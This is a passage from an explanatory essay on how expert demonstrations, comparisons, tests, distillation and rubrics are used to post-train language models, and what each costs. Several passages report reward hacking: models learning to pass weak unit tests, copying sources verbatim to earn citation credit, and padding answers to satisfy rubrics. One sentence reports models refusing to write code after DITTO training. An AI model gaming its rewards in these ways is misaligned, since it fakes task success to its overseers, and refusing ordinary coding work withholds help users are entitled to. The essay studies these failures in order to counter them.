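2. Find a point that keeps producing new points when repeatedly added to itself.
3. Convert those points back into solutions of the original equation.
4. Look for the positive whole-number solution with the smallest z.

With this help GPT-5 found the right answer. The other two models still failed.

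For GPT-5, a mathematician's outline of a few lines replaced a full worked solution. A developer could save the model's correct solution and train the model to produce it without the outline in the prompt, which resembles Anthropic's context distillation. The weaker models would have needed more detailed help. How much an expert has to write depends on which parts of the task the model can already do, and the expert may only need to name the method.

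Experts' explanations need checking as well. Surge AI's write-up of Grechuk's problem concludes that y must be a multiple of x³, but the equation implies the reverse, that x³ is a multiple of y. This is probably a slip in the write-up, and it doesn't affect the method Grechuk gave GPT-5. But a model trained on the text would learn the wrong conclusion, and an automatic check of the final answer might never reveal the error.

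Another mathematician's problem shows how the purpose of a written solution can change. Bartosz Naskręcki spent nearly twenty years developing a problem whose solution fills about 13 dense pages, and contributed it to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 solved it in one of 11 attempts, as NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports. The problem belongs to a test and not to a training set. But a model that solved a training problem that often could learn from its own attempts, without imitating the 13 pages. Those pages would still be valuable because they establish that the answer key is right. (With only 11 attempts, the true rate could of course be much lower.)

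Mathematicians still write solutions for training. In one advertisement, Mercor offers up to $60 an hour for original questions with step-by-step solutions. In *Mathematics Expert*, an advertisement for researchers with publications in leading journals, Mercor asks them to write and review problems and evaluate models' output.

The case for expert-written answers is stronger when a question has no answer key. Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions. One question asked biologists to summarize the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring how many genetic variants affect gene expression. Each answer took about two hours and cost about $200, so a set as large as LIMA's would cost about $200,000. A program can check the dates in such a summary, but it can't easily tell,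 as a biologist who has used the methods can, whether the summary omits an important method or misjudges one.

### Code needs tests, and agents need somewhere to work

Unit tests serve the same purpose for code as answer keys do for mathematics, but they are harder to write well. A program can pass a few tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that in earlier datasets, 30% to 60% of the passing programs they inspected were wrong. For their own dataset, they created additional tests by altering existing inputs and running programs known to be correct on them, which reduced the share to 4%.

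Here programmers' correct solutions were also used to produce test results. For reinforcement learning, an hour a programmer spends finding an input that breaks plausible but wrong programs may be more useful than an hour spent writing another correct program. A weak test also does more damage in training than in an evaluation, because the model will learn to write whatever passes.

An agent also needs files and systems to work with. For some of Mercor's projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents, such as slide decks and financial forecasts. In one project, the company is a mining business considering a move into data centers. A different team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model fails, and writes the ideal answers and rubrics.

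Social workers do similar work. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week of it as from 40 hours at her regular job. Her team of 40 writes prompts based on invented cases. In one, they ask a model to prepare the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's responses.

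Kozak's prompt contains much more than a question, and she uses her expertise to make the case it describes realistic. If real case files contain contradictions between what a parent says and what the school has recorded, a model trained on tidy invented files may never learn to notice them. This work is separate from writing demonstrations and making judgments, but both depend on it.

When Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools, annotators saw two possible next messages from the assistant in the middle of a conversation and marked the better one. If both had serious problems, they edited one. Meta had already fine-tuned the model on basic tool use with examples from earlier versions of Llama 3, which left the annotators less to correct. This is a sensible way to divide an expert's time because the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how much of it goes to comparing and how much to editing.

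### Another model as the author

If an ideal answer from a specialist costs $200, an obvious alternative is to have a strong model write it. NVIDIA did this early. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data used in post-training. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training.

Research agents have since learned mainly from model-written examples. DR Tulu's cold start used 16,000 examples from GPT-5. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained on questions from an automated pipeline. Strong open models wrote the sequences of reasoning and tool use, and Alibaba rejected those that didn't meet its standards. With an open model, a developer can see the full reasoning and keep using the same version, whereas the companies behind closed models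 can hide the reasoning or withdraw a model.

If people had written DR Tulu's 16,000 examples at $200 each, they would have cost $3.2 million. Most academic groups couldn't afford that, but it is less than Mercor says it pays its contractors in a day. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why open projects rely on model-written answers, but speed and quality probably matter more to a large developer. GPT-5 can write thousands of examples overnight, and few specialists want to document every search they make.

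Data sold as human work may also contain model-written material. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so. After a retail specialist on another project had her time per task cut from eight hours to three and a half, she used chatbots to help write prompts that other chatbots couldn't answer. A developer who buys such data to get what its models can't produce may be paying specialist rates to train on model output.

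### What imitation can transfer

An early study suggested that distillation was a poor substitute for real ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. As with LIMA, that figure includes ties. But on tasks that the training answers barely covered, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Training on more answers of the same general kind didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

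Even in that study, imitation worked better when aimed at a particular task. The models got worse at factual questions after fine-tuning on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's conversations, but improved after fine-tuning on its answers to questions of that type. Raghavendra and colleagues later found the same pattern with LIMA's data, which improved the style of a model's mathematical answers far more than their accuracy.

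Imitation worked much better for DeepSeek in 2025. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, much as it had trained R1-Zero, the model scored 47.0%. At this size, imitating a stronger model worked considerably better than learning from right and wrong answers alone.

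The two findings are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues mostly trained their imitators on finished answers to everyday requests, while DeepSeek's examples included long written-out reasoning on the kinds of problems the model would later face. DeepSeek's base model was also larger and had seen much more mathematics in pretraining. The 2023 result is a good reason not to judge an imitator by its style, but it doesn't show that distillation can't transfer reasoning.

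The distilled model still scored below its teacher, R1, which reached 79.8%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that extending the limits of what models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Who teaches the strongest model?

A developer with the best available model has no better model to copy, so it may have the most to gain from human experts. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of Mercor, which is consistent with this. But the evidence is weak, because developers with the strongest models also have the most money and need experts to test their models as well as to train them.

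Meta's two smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved significantly at programming when trained on data from a stronger model. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, didn't benefit from training on its own output and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write programs, ran them against tests, and asked it to fix the ones that failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. The tests made the model's own output useful by adding information it didn't have when it wrote the first version.

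A weaker model can also help train a stronger one. NVIDIA began Nemotron-4's post-training with conversations written by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral. The first models trained on these conversations outperformed Mixtral, and NVIDIA used an improved model to write the next round of data. This resembles the weak-to-strong generalization that Ye and colleagues observed.

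When a model teaches itself, the result depends heavily on how good the check is. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that the check accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability e. Then

> share of accepted answers that are right = p / ( p + (1 − p) · e )

| Chance that an answer is right | Check accepts 1% of wrong answers | Check accepts 10% of wrong answers |
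|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% right | 81% right |
| 1% | 50% right | 9% right |
| 0.1% | 9% right | 1% right |

A check that accepts one in ten wrong answers can produce useful training data when the model is right 30% of the time. For an answer as rare as clause C, 99% of the answers the same check accepted would be wrong. Sampling more answers would enlarge the training set without improving it. A developer could use a stricter check, or combine several that make different mistakes, but someone who knows the law would still have to design the checks for a liability clause.

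Models have gone furthest without better teachers in mathematics, where checks are also most reliable. Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model recently solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, and then several hundred other open problems. If those results hold up, no expert could have demonstrated the solutions, because nobody knew them. In contract drafting, by contrast, many lawyers can write a good liability clause, but no program can reliably check one.

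## How are written answers and judgments combined in training?

A developer training a model to draft liability clauses might have a few clauses written by lawyers, many choices between drafts, and a model that keeps producing new drafts. Developers usually train on the written clauses first and then on the choices. But an expert's writing can also be used in the later stages, as a correction to a draft, the winner of a comparison, help during reinforcement learning, or the standard for scoring new answers.

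### One stage after another

InstructGPT's order is still common, usually with automatic checks added. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained its Tülu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its later Olmo 3 models followed the same pattern. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, repeated those stages on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with two passes through the demonstrations, one through the comparisons, and then 450 steps of GRPO.

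The institute's public data for these stages includes 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). That is about eight demonstrations for every comparison, while Llama 2 had 51 comparisons for every demonstration. The main reason for the difference is probably that models can now write demonstrations by the million, so the ratio is no longer a good measure of how experts spend their time.

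In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a longer sequence they ran at Amazon. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The table leaves out three stages of training with tools, which came just before the final stage.

| Stage | Data | Source of the reward | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9,014,929 demonstrations | None | – |
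| Reasoning | 121,161 problems | Programs that check answers | 68.2 to 73.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions |
| Coding | 29,405 problems | Unit tests | 68.6 to 75.9 on LiveCodeBench |
| Following instructions | About 27,000 prompts and conversations | Programs and a model judge | 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations |
| RLHF | 75,815 prompts | A reward model | 83.1 to 89.1 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts |

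After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the official post-trained version of the same base model. Chang and colleagues therefore regard SFT as the stage that builds most of the model's ability, not as a warm-up. SFT was also the most expensive stage whose cost they could measure. They trained on the demonstrations three times, but test scores stopped improving during the first pass, so the other two passes added very little.

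The team commissioned no new human writing or judging. All the demonstrations came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1. The prompts for the last stage came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, but they didn't train on the human choices in it. An open reward model scored the new answers instead. Human judgment still had some influence through whatever comparisons that reward model had learned from.

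Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward. Unit tests are hard to exploit, so coding came early. The reward model came last so that training would have less time to exploit its mistakes. The main weakness of training in sequence is that a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved, because every stage changes the same weights. When the team ran RLHF on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, the model got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. The team acknowledges that some of its conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests.

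Reinforcement learning can also produce demonstrations. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. These demonstrations are written by the model and selected by reward, so the next version trains on the previous version's best answers. This only helps with answers the model already produces occasionally.

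For the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues removed problems that their model never solved in trial attempts, as well as those that a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solved. This saves computing time and removes faulty questions, but it also removes the problems for which an expert-written solution would be most valuable.

They were less strict with coding problems, keeping those that the model failed in all four trial attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 81% of the time. But training used 64 attempts at each problem, and such a model would succeed at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. Four failures are therefore weak evidence that a model needs a demonstration.

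### Turning a correction into training data

When people compared answers for Llama 3, Meta let them improve the answer they had chosen. The edited answer then ranked first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last.

Suppose the lawyer sees clauses A and B. A has no exception for personal injury, and B bases the cap on the wrong period. She chooses B, then corrects the period, which turns it into clause C. Her work gives the developer four training items:

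| Training item | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| C as a demonstration | How to write the whole clause |
| C preferred to B | The cap should use the fees of the previous twelve months |
| C preferred to A | The clause needs an exception for personal injury |
| B preferred to A | The missing exception is a worse fault than the wrong period |

If choosing takes her 15 minutes and correcting B takes 20, she finishes in 35 minutes. Comparing the drafts and then writing C from scratch would take two hours and 15 minutes. The three comparisons aren't independent opinions, because ranking C above B and B above A already places C above A. The developer also has to assume that her edit improved the clause, because nobody has compared the two versions blind. If she fixed the period but broke a cross-reference, the training data would still label C as better.

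*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan limited editing. The company sampled five answers to each prompt from its three best models and removed answers that were too similar. A model then scored the rest, and Baichuan dropped prompts whose answers were all good or all about equally good. Annotators ranked the remaining answers, rated each one separately and marked any errors. They rewrote an answer only when even the best one wasn't good enough.

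Under this rule, annotators do more editing on prompts with poor coverage. If each of five independent samples has a 30% chance of being good enough, all five fail about 17% of the time, so an annotator edits roughly one prompt in six. If the chance is 0.1%, the annotator edits 99.5% of prompts. When drafts are that poor, editing them may be no quicker than writing an answer from scratch.

Baichuan also used the separate ratings to fix a weakness of comparisons, which is that they leave the reward scale without a fixed point. If s_w and s_l are the annotators' ratings of the winning and losing answers, rescaled to a common range, the reward model's loss becomes

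> −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) + α · [ (r(x, y_w) − s_w)² + (r(x, y_l) − s_l)² ]

The first part is the ordinary comparison loss. The second penalizes scores that differ from the ratings, and α sets its weight. With ratings like these, a reward model can learn that both drafts are poor, as well as which is worse. Baichuan found that its reward model became more robust.

Baichuan's results don't show how much the edits helped. Baichuan applied its full recipe to Meta's Llama-3-70B base model, and the resulting model scored 74.5 on ArenaHard, compared with 46.6 for Meta's own version. But the recipe also included new prompts, reinforcement learning and averaging the weights of several trained models, any of which could have produced much of the gain.

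Editing also depends on annotators who can do it. Baichuan considered it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators to always write good answers to tasks that require expertise or creativity. For some of these tasks, it took good published texts and had a model write an instruction that each text would answer. A developer could do the same with contracts that publicly traded companies file with regulators. But those contracts contain the clauses two parties agreed to after negotiating, which may differ from what a lawyer would draft for the supplier.

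### Written answers that always win

Editing a draft produces a comparison between the original and the edited version. A developer can also pair a finished demonstration with almost any answer the model gives to the same prompt and assume the expert's answer is better, so nobody has to judge the pair.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, developed a method called DITTO that does this with fewer than ten demonstrations. It works as follows:

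1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Sample several new answers to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Make comparisons in which the demonstrations beat the model's answers and answers from later versions of the model beat answers from earlier ones.
4. Train on these comparisons with DPO, then go back to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the comparisons are between a demonstration and the current model's output, 20% are between a demonstration and an earlier version's output, and 10% are between outputs from two versions of the model. With seven demonstrations and ten samples for each in each of four rounds, a developer gets 280 pairs in which the demonstration is preferred. Comparisons between versions add thousands more pairs, but all of the data still depends on the seven demonstrations.

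The researchers tested DITTO on Mistral 7B, using seven texts by each of 20 writers. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. In a separate study, 16 people supplied four emails each, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then chose between new emails from the different methods. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
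|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 72.1% |
| SFT on the same texts | 56.8% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Mistral with the texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |

SPIN also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers, but it is meant for thousands of examples. It updates the reference model in every round, whereas DITTO keeps the reference fixed. When Shaikh and colleagues changed DITTO to update its reference model, its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%, perhaps because the model overfitted. Sampling all the losing answers at the start also lowered the win rate, to 57.3%. Sampling new losing answers during training therefore seems to contribute a lot to DITTO's advantage over SFT.

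One of the researchers also wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of answers. Training on pairs sampled from the original Mistral never brought the model close to the demonstrated style. Pairs sampled from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped, but even 500 weren't enough to match DITTO. Coverage explains this well, because people can't choose their own style if the model never writes in it. But one person's emails aren't enough to establish how many comparisons a demonstration is worth in general.

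DITTO's main weakness is that it assumes the expert's answer is always better than the model's. If lawyers would prefer the model's draft in 40% of pairs, those pairs would be labeled wrong, and training would push the model away from some of its best work. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can sometimes outperform the person it learns from. This is only possible if the person's answers aren't the best ones, so some of the labels may be wrong.

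These comparisons are also less precise than edits. When the lawyer corrects B, the pair differs only in the fee period. If a developer instead pairs the lawyer's clause with an unrelated draft, the two may also differ in length, layout and phrasing, such as her use of "howsoever arising". The model can learn any of these differences. That is the goal when imitating someone's emails, but it could be a distraction when training for legal accuracy. Models trained on writing with DITTO also sometimes refused to write code.

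Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used experts' answers both as demonstrations and as the preferred answers in comparisons. Over about a year, seven scholars looked for questions that language models answered in ways that didn't fit a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. For each question, they compared three models' answers and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one was unacceptable, they wrote a better answer, edited an existing one, or approved a model's answer unchanged.

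This gave 2,782 demonstrations. Pairing accepted answers with unacceptable ones gave another 5,386 comparisons without a separate round of judging. In 91% of these, the winner was an expert's answer. The researchers added the data to a much larger training set for a 4-billion-parameter model. Three senior scholars then compared the resulting models on 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which answer:

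| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the new demonstrations, against neither | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| With both kinds of new data, against demonstrations only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations clearly helped, although they made up only about one in a thousand of the SFT examples. The difference in the second row could easily be chance. That gain was probably small because the comparisons mostly reused answers the model had already learned to imitate. The model could still learn from them what to avoid, but they added few new examples of what to write.

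Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that the model trained on the new demonstrations gave answers more than twice as long on average, and that longer answers tended to win. They also acknowledge that the three judges had led the teams that created the data and often disagreed about individual questions. Still, all three judges preferred that model overall.

The teams also differed in how much they wrote. One supplied almost no unchanged model answers, and the new model won 80% of judgments on its test questions. Another took nearly half its answers directly from models, and the new model won 33% on its questions. A third wrote about 90% of its answers, and the new model won 41% on its questions. Writing might teach more than selecting, but this comparison is far from conclusive because the third team's result doesn't fit that pattern and the teams covered different subjects.

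### Help during reinforcement learning

An expert's solution can also make reinforcement learning possible on problems that Chang and colleagues would have thrown out. The developer can show the model the beginning of the solution as a hint and reward it for finishing correctly.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right if the previous ones were right. Showing some of the expert's steps changes its chances considerably:

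| Expert steps shown | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 39.8% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 88.2% |
| 9 | 50% | Over 99.9% |

With seven steps shown, the model can practice the last three. If it learns to get each of those right 90% of the time, its chance of success with only five steps shown rises from 3.1% to about 18%. The developer can then shorten the hint again. This resembles a curriculum of increasingly difficult problems, except that the expert writes one solution instead of a series of easier problems.

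Hints work less well when the difficulty is concentrated in one decision. Suppose the model usually ends the clause with a full stop, when it should write a comma and continue with the injury exception. A hint that includes the comma lets the model finish correctly, but the model never has to produce the comma itself. If the hint stops just before the comma, the model fails almost every time. SFT on the whole clause would train it on the comma directly.

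A hint also has to be enough for the model that receives it, as Grechuk's outline was for GPT-5 but not for the other two models. Because users won't supply the hint, the developer needs to test whether the model can succeed without it.

Alternatively, the developer can reward individual steps. The model sees the expert's work so far, reasons about what to do next and proposes a step. It gets a higher reward if that step matches the expert's. In the ten-step example, about half of its proposals would match, so it would have plenty to learn from even if it never solved the whole problem. Unlike SFT, this method doesn't require the model to copy the expert's reasoning word for word.

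With step rewards, the model may lose credit for a good step the expert didn't take. If the lawyer drafts the cap first and the exception second, a model that starts with the exception may score low even though its finished clause would be just as good. Step rewards therefore suit tasks with few good routes, or tasks where the person or program scoring the steps can recognize equivalent ones. They also require the expert to record her steps.

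Demonstrations can also help limit the side effects of reinforcement learning. Lin, Yang and colleagues report that Baichuan kept using its SFT examples during this stage, penalizing the model for changing its predictions on them rather than training it to imitate them. Baichuan had averaged several trained models to balance their strengths, and ordinary SFT at this stage would have weakened the resulting model. The penalty was meant to keep the model's behavior roughly the same on those examples while the reward changed it elsewhere.

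### Scoring against what an expert wrote

Many rewards already rely on a written reference. Chang and colleagues asked for a final answer in a fixed format on 83.5% of their reasoning problems and compared it with a reference answer, typically five tokens long. When answers are longer, a model can judge them against a reference. Baichuan found such scores reliable enough to use without annotators on some mathematics and reasoning tasks.

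Reference answers can be wrong. When Baichuan had a model expand short reference answers into full solutions, it told the model to treat each reference as 95% likely to be correct. A reference can also be too narrow. If a judge compares every draft with the lawyer's clause C, it may mark down clause D for being shorter, even though D is better.

A rubric avoids some of this by listing what a good answer needs and leaving the wording open. Shao and colleagues used the following score to train DR Tulu, their research agent:

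> score = (sum of weight × judge's mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

For each criterion, a judge model gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so meeting one lowers the score.

Suppose the lawyer gives a weight of 4 to the injury exception, 3 to the correct fee period, 1 to wording that fits the contract, and −2 to adding terms that nobody asked for. The positive weights add up to 8.

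| Clause | Points | Score | Score if she forgets the injury criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no exception | 3 + 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B: wrong period | 4 + 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| C: correct | 4 + 3 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C with unrequested terms | 4 + 3 + 1 − 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If she chose B over A, the developer would learn only that she prefers B. Her rubric also records why. The top score is meaningful too, and C and D each receive it the first time they appear. A and B each earn credit for the part they get right, so the model might learn to combine those parts even if it rarely writes C at first.

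But the last column shows how much depends on the rubric's author. If she leaves out the injury exception, A scores as well as C, and training will make A more common because the model already writes it far more often than C. A lawyer comparing A with B would probably notice the missing exception on reading them. Rubrics work best when experts can say in advance what matters, while comparisons are more useful for problems they recognize only on seeing them.

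A small amount of human writing can supply rubrics for many training prompts. For their instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues started from a hand-written pool of single requirements, such as limits on length. A model combined them into 14,000 prompts with two to six requirements each and wrote a program to check each requirement. After training on these prompts and 13,000 longer conversations, accuracy on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar requirements, rose from 63.8% to 77.8%. Legal criteria would be harder to multiply this way because a program can't check whether an exception is adequate.

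### Rubrics that change during training

Models wrote most of the rubrics for DR Tulu, so its results aren't direct evidence about experts' rubrics. They do show that a rubric's author benefits from knowing more than the model in training. Before training, GPT-4.1 received each question along with documents from a web search, and wrote the initial criteria. Shao and colleagues compared these with two simpler kinds of scoring in short runs that started from an early SFT model:

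| Scoring | Average over four tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 37.5 |
| One general instruction for all questions | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Rubrics written without searching | 55.6 | 34.8 |
| Rubrics written after searching | 56.7 | 37.9 |

The differences are modest, but training with rubrics written without a web search made the model worse on the medical test. Judges can accurately grade an answer against the wrong criteria. A specialist could add knowledge that a web search misses, though these runs didn't test that.

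The full method also revises its rubrics as the model improves. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's answers to the same question, along with the model's search results, and writes new criteria for faults in the answers and for strengths the existing rubric misses. The developer removes any criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores differ most.

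Removing such criteria makes sense because GRPO learns only from differences between answers. But if every draft omitted the injury exception, that criterion would not distinguish between them. DR Tulu keeps its initial rubrics throughout training and adds the changing ones to them, so essential criteria can remain even when no answer meets them.

The revised rubrics raised average scores by up to two points over the initial ones alone, and the gap widened as training continued. The method doesn't seem to depend on a much stronger model as judge. The average was 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote and applied the rubrics, and 59.6 when OpenAI's models did.

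Revision also helps to counter cheating. DR Tulu's reward included credit for accurate citations, which a model can earn by copying passages word for word from its sources. A new criterion with a negative weight can penalize this, but only after a person or a model has detected the copying. A model could also pad its answers to mention every item on the list, or satisfy each criterion only halfway. A answer that halfway satisfied every criterion would score 0.5, the same as clause A, although it might be of no use to the client.

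Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better results on their tests. People had written or checked the rubrics for those tests, which made them an independent measure. The lawyer's employer would need an independent measure too. If the lawyer regularly read a few of the highest-scoring clauses, she could spot what her checklist had missed and add it before the model learned to leave it out.
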